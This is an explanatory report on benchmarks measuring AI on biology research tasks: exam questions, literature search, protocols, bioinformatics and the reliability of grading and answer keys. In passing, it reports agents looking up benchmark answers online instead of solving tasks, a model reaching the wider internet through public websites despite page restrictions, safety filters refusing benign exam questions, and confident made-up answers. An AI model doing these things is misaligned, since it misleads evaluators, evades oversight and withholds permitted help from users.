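# Which biology research tasks AI could do well by the mid-2020s, and which benchmarks track each

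## How is AI tested on biology research tasks?

Biologists do much of their research at a desk. They read papers, search databases, write and fix protocols (step-by-step procedures for laboratory experiments), design stretches of DNA, and analyse sequencing data by computer (bioinformatics). General-purpose AI systems now do some of this work. They are either language models, which learn from text and often images and answer in text, or agents, which are language models that work in steps with tools such as web search, code execution or databases. Researchers measure and compare these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Almost none of these benchmarks test wet-lab work, in which people handle biological materials.

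AlphaFold, the best-known AI in biology, is a specialised predictor that takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and predicts the shape into which the protein folds. Its second version earned its lead developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A specialised predictor does one job on one kind of data, so it cannot read a paper or work out why an experiment failed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes the line between these predictors and general assistants as fuzzy, because some models, such as Evo, learn from large collections of biological sequences much as language models learn from text, and the best general assistants may come to use AlphaFold as a tool.

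### The picture in September 2025

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, published that report in September 2025 on commission from Google DeepMind. It lists desk-research tasks in biology, with the benchmarks for each and the progress up to that point.

| Task | Benchmarks | Progress by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| School-level biology questions | Biology parts of MMLU, school exams | Solved, though reliability was still improving |
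| Graduate-level multiple-choice questions | GPQA | Steady |
| Open-ended questions about wet-lab protocols | Open-ended ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench | Steady |
| Well-defined questions about recent papers | LitQA | Steady |
| End-to-end bioinformatics analyses | BixBench | Not yet clear; steady on easier tests such as BioCoder and ScienceAgentBench |
| Open-ended research questions, hypotheses and choice of experiments | No benchmark covers the whole task | Demonstrations suggest some |

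Progress is smaller towards the bottom of the table, where the tasks look most like research. Epoch AI, which also fitted curves to past scores to project them to 2030, described the AI of the time as mostly an "error-prone search engine for specialist knowledge". The bioinformatics row is limited evidence of a trend because BixBench was only months old. In 2026, *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, called BixBench mostly saturated, meaning that the top scores were too close to the ceiling to separate the best models.

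### LAB-Bench

ProtocolQA and LitQA are part of LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark. FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that wants to automate scientific research, released it in July 2024. The benchmark has 2,457 questions in eight categories: research papers, supplementary files, figures, tables, databases, protocols, DNA and protein sequences, and molecular cloning (cutting and joining DNA to make a new construct).

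Most science benchmarks in 2024 measured knowledge, but *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024) was designed to measure whether a model could carry out the tasks that make up research. Rodriques regarded human-level scores across the suite as necessary but not sufficient for a useful AI collaborator, but thought that high accuracy on one category, Cloning Scenarios, would probably be sufficient evidence of a useful assistant. This category has 41 multi-step problems, each of which should take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. That is a small number of questions to support such a conclusion, particularly since every question in LAB-Bench is multiple choice. FutureHouse chose the format because, for most categories, it did not trust the models of 2024 to mark free-text answers.

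### What each test format can miss

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark objectively, but a model can pick the right option without being able to produce the answer itself. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option from the options alone, without the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark with four options per question, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. A language model wrote the additional wrong options in MMLU-Pro, and they apparently differ from the right ones in ways that a classifier can learn.

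Some correct answers given without seeing the question may be harmless, because a model might work out from the options what the question must have been, which takes real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) therefore also asks the model to reconstruct the missing question, and counts an item as flawed only if the model picks the right option but guesses the wrong question. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that could use shortcuts in the options does not necessarily do so when it can see the question.

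The usual correction for guessing is a chance-normalised score, which puts random guessing at 0 and a perfect paper at 1:

normalised score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that gets 60% on four-option questions has a normalised score of (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.47. The formula corrects only for blind guessing. The model that never saw the questions still has a normalised score of 0.19 on MMLU and 0.34 on MMLU-Pro.

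In open-response questions, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. A second language model, called a model grader, then compares that answer with a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested how well different grading methods agreed with a rule-based program that could verify answers to hard mathematics problems. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, a very small grader with the reference answer scored 0.97. A far larger model without the reference scored 0.72, and multiple-choice marking of the same problems scored 0.26. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, graders with a reference agreed with human markers about as well as the humans agreed with one another.

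The method needs questions with one identifiable right answer, but many biology questions have several. It also means that scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tests. OpenAI, for example, converted ProtocolQA to open response for its own model reports. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, note that outsiders cannot follow such changes unless developers document them.

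When a task has many valid answers, a program can sometimes check the output directly. One example is designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that set where the copying reaction PCR starts. A given gene may have many workable pairs. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, runs a simulated PCR with the primers the model proposes and checks the result, so no grader has to exercise judgement. This method requires a checking program, which rules out most of the interesting questions in biology, and primers that work in a simulation can still fail in the lab.

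To grade longer answers, benchmark designers write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. LifeSciBench, which OpenAI built with 173 scientists, has 750 tasks and 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. One task supplies gene-activity data from a slide of cervical cancer and asks for the most promising targeted therapies. Its rubric gives ten points for identifying the two clusters of tumour spots and three for acknowledging that another class of drug may do little for this patient. Because rubrics give credit for partial work, the same model can look middling by its average score and poor by its pass rate. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, the best model that Liu and colleagues tested, earned 58% of the points on average but passed only 36% of the tasks, with a pass requiring at least 70% of the points.

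Rubrics also reintroduce the grader's judgement, and model graders have known biases, such as preferring their own writing. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 178 real requests that scientists and other users had sent to an AI agent, and had three language models score the results. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on the pooled scores, but two of the three judges preferred Claude Opus 5. Brueckner and colleagues trust the broad ordering of the models, but they treat the absolute scores as dependent on the judging panel and leave first place unresolved.

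Bioinformatics benchmarks such as BixBench compare the model's result with the conclusion of a scientist who analysed the same data. But two competent analysts may filter or model a dataset differently and reach different answers, so a model that disagrees with the scientist may not be wrong. Anthropic made this objection when it introduced a rival benchmark, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. The objection is sound, although Anthropic had an interest in making it.

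### What a score depends on

An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on the same questions under stated conditions, and those conditions can determine whether humans or models score higher. FutureHouse let the people who took LAB-Bench use any tools except AI chat tools, but gave the models no tools. Many of the questions about databases and sequences require a tool, so the humans' lead on those questions was partly due to their tools. The Cloning Scenarios were so laborious that the human participants often did not think them worth their time. Rodriques warned that the resulting baseline may be "unreasonably low" for trained molecular biologists, so a model that beats it would not necessarily beat an expert making a full effort.

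McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report who the human participants were, how they recruited them and elicited their performance, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Such detail is rare, at least for benchmarks that combine images and text. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on such benchmarks and lists 49 with a human baseline and one that states a time limit.

Models can all score above humans and still differ clearly from one another, so matching humans is also different from saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the observed ceiling. If the models are merely bunched together, perhaps at a low score, they call it stagnation. They measure bunching with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best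 models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its uncertainty. On a 400-question test, with their deliberately cautious estimate of the uncertainty, a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 93% give an index of about 0.93, while scores of 60% and 40% give 0.19.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 text benchmarks were saturated. Benchmarks that experts assembled took longer to saturate. Keeping test questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

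The better reason to keep questions private is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. FutureHouse published 80% of LAB-Bench and held back the other 20%, so a much higher score on the public part would be a sign of contamination. A newer form of the problem is that agents can look for the answers during the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a public site for AI models and datasets, instead of solving the task. Both LAB-Bench and LABBench2 are on Hugging Face, and many LABBench2 tasks call for web search.

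Scores also depend on the harness, meaning the software, tools and limits within which a model works during the test. Brueckner and colleagues used the same harness for all nine models because changing the harness can affect an agent's results about as much as changing the model. A harness can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. When Laurent and colleagues supplied DNA sequences as files, GPT-5.2 Pro's score fell because its interface did not accept the file types.

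### LABBench2

By early 2026, models had saturated some parts of LAB-Bench or passed its human scores. Edison Scientific, another San Francisco organisation that aims to automate discovery, released a replacement, LABBench2, in February. *LABBench2* (Laurent, 2026) initially listed 1,892 tasks in 11 categories, and the paper's May 2026 version lists 1,912. The new suite keeps the old subjects and adds patents, clinical trials, and questions about why experts excluded a particular study from a systematic review. It has no multiple-choice questions, and most tasks are open-response. Programs check the sequence and cloning work.

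Biologists who had PhDs or were working toward them wrote most of the questions about papers and protocols. For the literature questions, they were told to choose answers that appeared only in the intended source and that no other source contradicted. Each question then went through several rounds of review. The systematic-review questions came from 100 published reviews, whose panels had recorded why they excluded studies.

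The most useful change in LABBench2 is that it asks some questions in several versions, which differ in how much source material the model receives. A model may get a figure as an image, the whole paper containing the figure, or only the question, so that it must find the paper itself. Sequence tasks similarly provide the DNA in the prompt or in a file, or require the model to find it in a public database. If a model succeeds with the image and fails without it, its weakness is finding the figure, not reading it. Laurent and colleagues also ran the models with and without web search and code execution, which removes much of the ambiguity that tools had caused in LAB-Bench.

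The total of 1,912 tasks makes the suite look broader than it is. The 603 figure and table tasks are 201 questions in three versions each. The 400 sequence tasks come from 20 templates with 20 variants each, so a model that cannot do one kind of calculation may fail all 20 variants. There are only 14 cloning tasks, so each is worth about seven percentage points of the cloning score.

Across the subjects both suites cover, the same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. Switching from multiple-choice to open-response questions can cause part of such a drop. A model that knows 47% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will score about 60% on four-option questions and 47% on open-response ones, a difference of 13 points. Laurent and colleagues attribute the gap to both the open-response format and the more realistic settings, where the model often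 has to find the paper or read the file first.

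## Can AI answer school and graduate exam questions in biology?

School biology was the first of these tasks that language models did well. They reached the level of good students in 2022 and 2023 and outscored graduate specialists on at least one exam in 2024. By late 2026, the exams written to replace the older ones were also becoming too easy for the models. The biology scores need careful interpretation because some of these exams contain very few biology questions and others have errors in their answer keys.

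### School and college exams

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the benchmark with the longest record of AI results on these exam questions. Students collected its questions from free online sources, including practice material for graduate-school and medical licensing exams. The test has 310 questions on high-school biology and 144 on college biology, with anatomy, virology and medical genetics as separate subjects. The high-school questions are at about the level of the Advanced Placement (AP) courses that American schools teach for college credit. The model gets only the question and four answer options, whereas PubMedQA also provides a research abstract.

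GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 44% across all 57 subjects. Crowd workers scored about 35%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score about 90% in their own subjects. Scores in biology then rose faster than the average. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla model scored 80% in both biology subjects, compared with 68% overall and 31% in abstract algebra. GPT-4 reached 86% overall in March 2023, and *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), by Nori, King and colleagues at Microsoft, reported about 95% in college biology. That is about seven wrong answers out of 144, which leaves very little room to distinguish between good models. Models probably did well in biology early because school and college exams mostly test well-documented facts, which appear many times in the models' training text.

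OpenAI also tested GPT-4 on whole exams, including the questions that need a written answer. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 got a 5 in AP Biology, the top grade, and GPT-3.5 got a 4. OpenAI put GPT-4's grade at the 85th to 100th percentile, a range that covers all students who get a 5. On the 2020 semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, GPT-4 scored 87 points out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 43. GPT-4's score placed it in the 99th percentile or above on an exam that students can take only after getting through an earlier round. Where some of the questions had appeared in the training data, OpenAI scored the model again without them and reported the lower of the two results.

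### High averages and unreliable answers

Models that averaged 90% or more were still not dependable, partly because they were sensitive to the form of a question. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that trivial changes to MMLU, such as reordering the answer options, moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

Confident errors are the more serious problem for a working scientist. Most exams score a wrong answer the same as a blank, so guessing can only help, but in research a wrong answer can waste weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model was more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false factual claims. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently despite being unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude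 Fable 5.1, released in September, similarly reports that on factual questions without tools, the model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 had, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

Some testers now directly score whether models avoid making up answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, gives its knowledge benchmark 15% of the weight in its main index, and a third of that is for avoiding made-up answers.

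Small error rates also add up. A literature summary or an experimental plan can easily depend on ten facts, and a model that is right 95% of the time on independent questions gets ten in a row right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

### GPQA and "Google-proof" questions

With school and college questions nearly used up, Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) wrote *GPQA*, a set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They wanted questions that a clever outsider could not answer even with a search engine, and the procedure for getting them was elaborate:

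1. A specialist who had a PhD or was working toward one wrote a question in their own field.
2. A second specialist in the field answered it and suggested improvements, and the writer revised it.
3. Another specialist answered the revised version.
4. Three non-experts tried it. They were specialists in other fields, with unlimited time and full use of the web except for AI assistants.

The non-experts had to spend at least 15 minutes on each question and took 37 minutes on average. Question writers earned bonuses when the specialists got a question right and the non-experts got it wrong.

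Specialists scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised once they saw the answer. Non-experts scored 34%, nine points better than guessing, and GPT-4 scored 39%. Biology was the least Google-proof of the three subjects. In the larger pool of questions from which Rein and colleagues drew the main set, non-experts scored 43% in biology, compared with 31% to 33% in chemistry and physics.

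Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. For each question, both specialists had to agree with the key (or the second had to recognise an error of their own), and at most one of the three non-experts could be right. The non-expert requirement is a fairly weak filter for any individual question. If each non-expert has a 70% chance of finding the answer online, the question is clearly not Google-proof, but it still has about a 22% chance of passing because two or all three of them could miss it. "Google-proof" fairly describes the set as a whole, but some easily searchable questions probably got in.

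### What 19 questions can measure

GPQA Diamond has 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and only 19 biology questions. Fifteen of the 19 are on molecular biology and four are on genetics, with none on ecology, physiology or neuroscience. Biology therefore makes up less than a tenth of the score when a company announces a GPQA Diamond result as evidence of graduate-level science ability.

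The usual standard error for a score p on n questions is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 90% on 19 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 19), or 0.069, which gives a 95% margin of roughly 13.5 points either way. That range extends past 100%, so the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%, is better for scores near the ceiling. For 17 right answers out of 19 (89%), the Wilson interval is 69% to 97%. Even a perfect 19 out of 19 is compatible with a true accuracy of 83%. The calculation treats the 19 questions as a random sample of all possible graduate biology questions, which is a generous assumption because they come from two subfields.

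Running the model many times does not help much. It averages out random variation in the model's answers to each question, but there are still only 19 questions.

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of its o1 models, reports scores in biology and physics. OpenAI had each model answer every question 64 times and took the most common answer. Of the 19 biology questions, GPT-4o got 12 right, o1-preview got 14, and the stronger o1 got 13. In physics, GPT-4o scored 69% and o1 scored 94%. A difference of one or two questions is too small to establish whether training models to reason at length helped in biology as it seems to have in physics. It may not have, since biology questions often depend more on knowing things than on working them out.

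MMLU-Pro measures performance much more precisely because it has 717 biology questions, enough to give a score of 90% a margin of error of about two points. The benchmark's weakness is that its wrong options can give away the right answer, as Chandak and colleagues found.

### GPQA scores up to late 2026

Overall Diamond scores rose quickly. GPT-4 scored about 39% at the end of 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 50% in March 2024. In September 2024, o1 reached 78%, above the 70% that OpenAI measured for PhD holders it recruited to take the same test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92% in November 2025. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 96.0% for Astra, 95.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Claude Fable 5.1.

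A score of 96% means about 190 right answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 92% to 98%. Astra and Fable 5.1 differ by only four or five questions. OpenAI also reports each model's best result at any level of reasoning effort, which raises all the scores slightly. GPQA is no longer useful for comparing leading models, and testers have mostly stopped using it. Anthropic left it out of the summary table for Opus 5 in July, and by October Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests.

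Safety filters complicate benchmark scores, particularly in biology. Claude Fable 5 blocks some requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge could help an attacker. When a filter blocks a request, the system can pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI measured 93% on GPQA Diamond with this fallback, and 56% when it counted refusals as failures. The difference is about 74 questions, and the set has only 19 in biology, so the filters must have blocked many chemistry or physics questions too. The 93% is therefore the combined score of two models, and a scientist who used Fable 5 without the fallback would have gotten far fewer correct answers than it suggests.

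### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) to be harder than earlier benchmarks. It has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, including about 275 (11%) in biology and medicine. Most questions on the exam require a short, exact answer, and about a quarter are multiple choice. Specialists around the world wrote the questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. One biology question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Very few people know the answer, and the question has little to do with most biologists' daily work.

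The organisers accepted a question for human review only if the leading models of the time had failed it. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. The filter guaranteed low scores at launch, when GPT-4o got about 3% and o1 about 8%. The more informative early result was that when the organisers asked the models how sure they were, all of them reported high confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong.

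Scores then rose from under 10% to about 60% in roughly 20 months. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% without tools in November 2025. The table gives later scores, all reported by the developers. R&D World (2026) compiled the scores for the first three models, and Anthropic and OpenAI published the rest in September 2026.

| Model | HLE without tools | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
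| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 57.2% |

Web search and code execution added eleven points to GPT-5.5's score but only four to Fable 5.1's. Fable 5.1, the stronger model, may have already known most of what a search could find. Scores with tools may also be limited by questions that searching can't answer, including some with wrong answer keys.

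Differences of about a point in this table are not meaningful. Anthropic published 56.3% and 64.7% for Opus 5 in July, then 56.6% and 63.6% for the same model in September. The developers' tables also give only one score for the whole exam. This is a pity, because the exam has about 275 biology and medicine questions, enough to measure a score of 60% to within about six points either way. GPQA's 19 biology questions give a much less precise score.

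When a model has web access during a test, testers also have to stop it from finding the answers. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss HLE and had another model check the transcripts for copied answers, which were marked wrong. It also restricted which pages the model could open, after finding in internal tests that a model could run its own code through public websites and reach the wider internet that way.

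### FrontierScience

Each question in GPQA and HLE has one short answer. OpenAI released FrontierScience on 16 December 2025 to compare questions of this kind with ones closer to research. It covers physics, chemistry and biology in an olympiad track and a research track. According to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*, it has more than 700 questions, and the writers included 42 medallists from international science olympiads. OpenAI's published scores use a core set of 100 olympiad questions and 60 research questions.

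Olympiad questions have a short answer that a grader can check. Research questions are open-ended pieces of a scientific problem, and GPT-5 marks each response against a ten-point rubric that also gives credit for intermediate steps. A response needs seven points to count as correct. Dataconomy reported these results:

| Model | Olympiad track | Research track |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 25.2% |
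| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.1% | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 17.5% |
| Grok 4 | not reported | 15.9% |

GPT-5.2 scored 52 points lower on the research track than on the exam track, a gap that got most of the attention and that eWEEK presented as a collapse on open-ended work. Some of the gap is surely real, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model is at research than at exams, because the two tracks have different questions, graders and pass rules. The research track's pass mark can make a model look much worse than its average score would, as on LifeSciBench.

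The evidence on biology is limited here too. A score of 25% on 60 questions has a margin of error of about 11 points, and because the questions cover three subjects, only around 20 are on biology. GPT-5.2 scored highest, even though OpenAI chose the questions partly by testing them on its own models, which may have made the benchmark harder for those models than for their competitors.

### Wrong answers in the key

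All these scores depend on the answer key being right. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, rechecked thousands of MMLU questions by hand and released the corrected set as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain an error. The keyed answer may be wrong, two options or none may be right, or the question may be too unclear to answer. Virology was the worst subject they examined, with errors in 57% of the questions they checked. For example, one question's keyed answer for preventing Ebola outbreaks was to send the American army to West Africa.

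A wrong key costs a perfect answerer a mark. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the accuracy on the sound questions, and m the rate at which a model happens to give the same wrong answer as the key. Then:

score = a(1 − e) + m·e

Someone who always gives the true answer has a = 1 and m = 0, so their score is 1 − e. MMLU has errors in 6.5% of its questions, so this person would score about 93.5% if they lost a mark on every flawed question. OpenAI's o1 reached about 92% in 2024, so mistakes in the test would account for most of the 8% it missed.

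Models can score above this ceiling, however. In virology, the formula gives a ceiling of 43%, but Chinchilla scored 54% in 2022. Some flawed questions are only badly worded, and a model can still choose the intended answer. A model can also choose it because it learned the same misconception as the question writer, or because it was trained on the answer key. A score above the ceiling is therefore a warning sign about the test, the model, or both.

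HLE has a worse version of the problem. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which created LAB-Bench, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. FutureHouse ran an AI literature-search agent on the text-only questions in those subjects and had human experts check a sample. It estimated that published research directly contradicts the official answers to 29% of the questions, plus or minus about four percentage points. The best-known example is a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. Chemists predict that it would be a solid and too reactive to count as noble.

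FutureHouse blamed the way the organisers had collected the questions. Contributors won prizes for questions that models failed, and reviewers did not have to verify a full explanation if that would take more than five minutes. A good model usually fails a question with a wrong answer key, so keeping only the questions that models failed raises the share with wrong keys. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key and all 3,500 of these stumped the models. They would have made up 27% of the 13,000 questions that went on to human review, and the reviewers would have had to catch most of them.

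The HLE organisers replied with their own review and announced a version of the exam that they would keep updating. Their experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of the biology, chemistry and health questions, and on about 15% across the exam. The 18% figure is lower than FutureHouse's but still very high for an exam. The two reviews measured slightly different things, since an expert can disagree with an answer that no paper contradicts. FutureHouse's method probably leans towards finding errors, because an agent that searches for contradicting evidence will often find some, and a paper can contradict a correct answer.

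How to read a model's score depends a good deal on which estimate of the error rate is closer. Suppose a model scores 65% on the biology and chemistry questions and never matches a wrong answer key. If 18% of the keys are wrong, it is getting 79% of the questions with correct keys right. If 29% are wrong, it is getting 92% right, and the exam can measure little further progress in those subjects. By September 2026, the best models with tools had clustered in the mid-sixties, about where one would expect progress on such an exam to start looking slow.

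Several groups have tried to correct the exam. *HLE-Verified* (2026) accepted only about a quarter of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised a little under half, and left 689 as uncertain. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Scores on the corrected versions cannot be compared with older scores. HLE is not the only very hard exam to need corrections. When Anthropic used CritPt, a set of 71 physics problems written by active researchers, it had experts correct the wording of 31.

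GPQA Diamond seems to have far fewer errors, perhaps because two specialists had to agree on each question. If models can match 96% of its answer key, at most about eight of the 198 answers can be wrong, unless the models reproduce the key's errors.

### From exam scores to research

Exam results show that models have a very broad knowledge of biology and can often reason from it to a definite answer. This is useful in research, where a model that passes GPQA can explain an unfamiliar technique or gene to a scientist from another field. A model that failed GPQA would probably make a poor assistant. Among the leading models, though, exam scores now barely predict which does better at longer scientific work.

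OpenAI's September 2026 tables allow a direct comparison. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from real research workflows in the life sciences and other fields. In each task, an agent works at the command line, and a program checks the files the agent produces.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE with tools | Terminal-Bench-Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not listed | 22.4% |
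| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 have the same GPQA score, but Fable 5.1 completed far more of the research tasks. Astra has the lowest HLE score of the four models listed but the highest score on the research tasks. Fable 5's research score may understate its ability, because its safety filters interrupted 26% of its runs on a similar benchmark. Even excluding Fable 5, models with GPQA scores within three points of one another have research scores ranging from 22% to 65%.

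Astra also scored lower on biology research benchmarks than on GPQA. It got 96.0% on GPQA and, in the same month, 60.3% on LifeSciBench and 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a benchmark of genetics data analysis.

Exam questions differ from research partly because they supply the relevant facts, have a known answer, and usually hint at what kind of answer it is. The person who wrote the question has already done the part of the work that many scientists find hardest. In a research project, someone has to decide which question to ask, notice that a sample was mislabelled, or realise that the data cannot settle the matter, and multiple-choice scores don't measure any of these abilities.

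Biology questions also differ from recent research in topic. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) compared biology papers from 2020 to 2024 with the biology questions in three large sets used to train reasoning models. Computational biology accounts for 45% of the papers but 0.6% of the questions in a set taken from university textbooks. Botany and zoology together account for under 1% of the papers but more than a quarter of the textbook questions. A language model sorted the questions into topics with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false labels) of only 73%, so the smaller percentages are rough, but labelling errors do not explain a gap this wide. These are training sets, not exams, though exam questions drawn from textbooks and courses are likely to lean the same way.

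Hsu and colleagues also trained a small model on questions they had generated from research papers, and it improved by about 9% on biology benchmarks. That suggests some of the weakness comes from training data, which developers can change fairly easily.

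## Can AI find answers in the research literature?

A biologist often needs a detail that appears in only one of the tens of millions of papers listed in PubMed, the main public index of biomedical research. By early 2026, the best language models with web search could find such details about 85% of the time. They were much less reliable at drawing correct conclusions from many studies, and their references did not always support their claims.

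Literature benchmarks with similar names test different skills. Some give the model an abstract and a question about it. Others give only the question, so the model has to find the right paper and read its full text. One tests whether the model can judge if a study is suitable evidence for a question.

### Answering from a supplied abstract

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built *PubMedQA* from papers whose titles are questions. The model gets the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and answers yes, no or maybe. One question is whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. In the abstract, 16% of the patients on statins developed it, compared with 33% of the others, so the right answer is yes.

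That answer is right only as a reading of the abstract. The study compared patients at a single hospital, and in 2016 a randomised trial of 1,922 heart-surgery patients found that the statin rosuvastatin did not prevent atrial fibrillation. A model that answered no based on the later trial would be marked wrong.

PubMedQA asks models to answer research questions with yes, no or maybe, based on shortened abstracts. Always answering yes scores 55%. The best model of 2019 scored 68%, and a human annotator who worked from the same shortened abstracts scored 78%. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers got 82% from GPT-4 with specially designed prompts. Since then, the benchmark has been of little use for comparing strong models, because many of the remaining errors are probably disputes over whether an abstract justifies a yes or only a maybe.

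BioASQ, a yearly competition that began in 2013, tests how well AI systems find and use answers in biomedical papers. Biomedical experts write the questions, and Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023) published a collection of more than 4,700. The answer can be a yes or no, a name, a list or a short summary. One question asks whether Hirschsprung disease, a birth defect of the nerves in the bowel, follows the inheritance pattern of a single gene or has many causes. The reference answer is that forms belonging to a wider syndrome mostly follow single-gene patterns, while isolated cases involve several genes. In one stage, systems search PubMed abstracts for relevant passages, and in another they answer from passages that the experts chose. Given those passages, the top systems now answer well over 90% of the yes/no questions correctly in many rounds, but they do much worse on names and lists.

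Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) objected in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* that such tests restrict the model to abstracts or a fixed collection, or give it the relevant paper. Finding the right abstract is most of the work of a literature search.

### Questions that only one paper answers

FutureHouse's LitQA benchmarks require the model to search the literature itself. The first, from 2023, had 50 multiple-choice questions. LitQA2 has 248, with 199 public and 49 held out for testing, according to *Aviary* (2024), a FutureHouse paper on training agents for scientific tasks.

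LitQA2 was designed around obscure intermediate findings in very recent papers. Each answer had to be in the body of the paper, not the abstract, and ideally nowhere else in the scientific literature. FutureHouse dropped any question that an existing AI system or a human checker could answer from another source.

These rules make the test hard to pass from memory or by skimming abstracts. They also give each question one correct paper, so testers can check a model's source by comparing the DOI (a permanent identifier) it cites with that paper's DOI. The protection against memory weakens over time, though, because a paper that was new in 2024 may well be in the training data of a 2026 model.

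LitQA2's questions are also somewhat artificial because each answer appears in only one paper. No other paper disputes the finding, so the model never has to decide between conflicting results. The benchmark measures how well a model can find an isolated fact, which is useful but only the first step in a literature review.

### How a retrieval agent works

Skarlinski and colleagues used LitQA2 to develop PaperQA2, an agent that searches the literature and answers from what it finds. It works roughly like this:

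1. The agent turns the question into keywords and collects candidate papers.
2. Software converts the papers to plain text and cuts them into passages.
3. A ranking program compares each passage with the question and keeps the closest matches, 30 by default.
4. A language model reads those passages one at a time, summarises whatever bears on the question, and scores its relevance.
5. The agent can look for more papers by following citations to and from the useful ones.
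6. A language model writes an answer from the highest-scoring summaries, with citations, or reports that it has too little information.

The agent chooses which step to take next, so it can try new keywords if the first search finds little. It used an average of 14.5 papers per question. A version with a fixed sequence of steps was significantly less accurate, and Skarlinski and colleagues attributed this to its inability to search again.

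Step 4 is expensive, but accuracy fell significantly without it. The step also needs a capable model. When GPT-3.5 Turbo or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 wrote the summaries, the results were worse than with no summaries. Having the model read ten passages instead of one helped a lot, but raising the number to 30 helped only a little more. Better conversion of the papers to text made no significant difference, probably because the answer to a LitQA2 question is usually in a single passage.

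### PaperQA2 and human researchers

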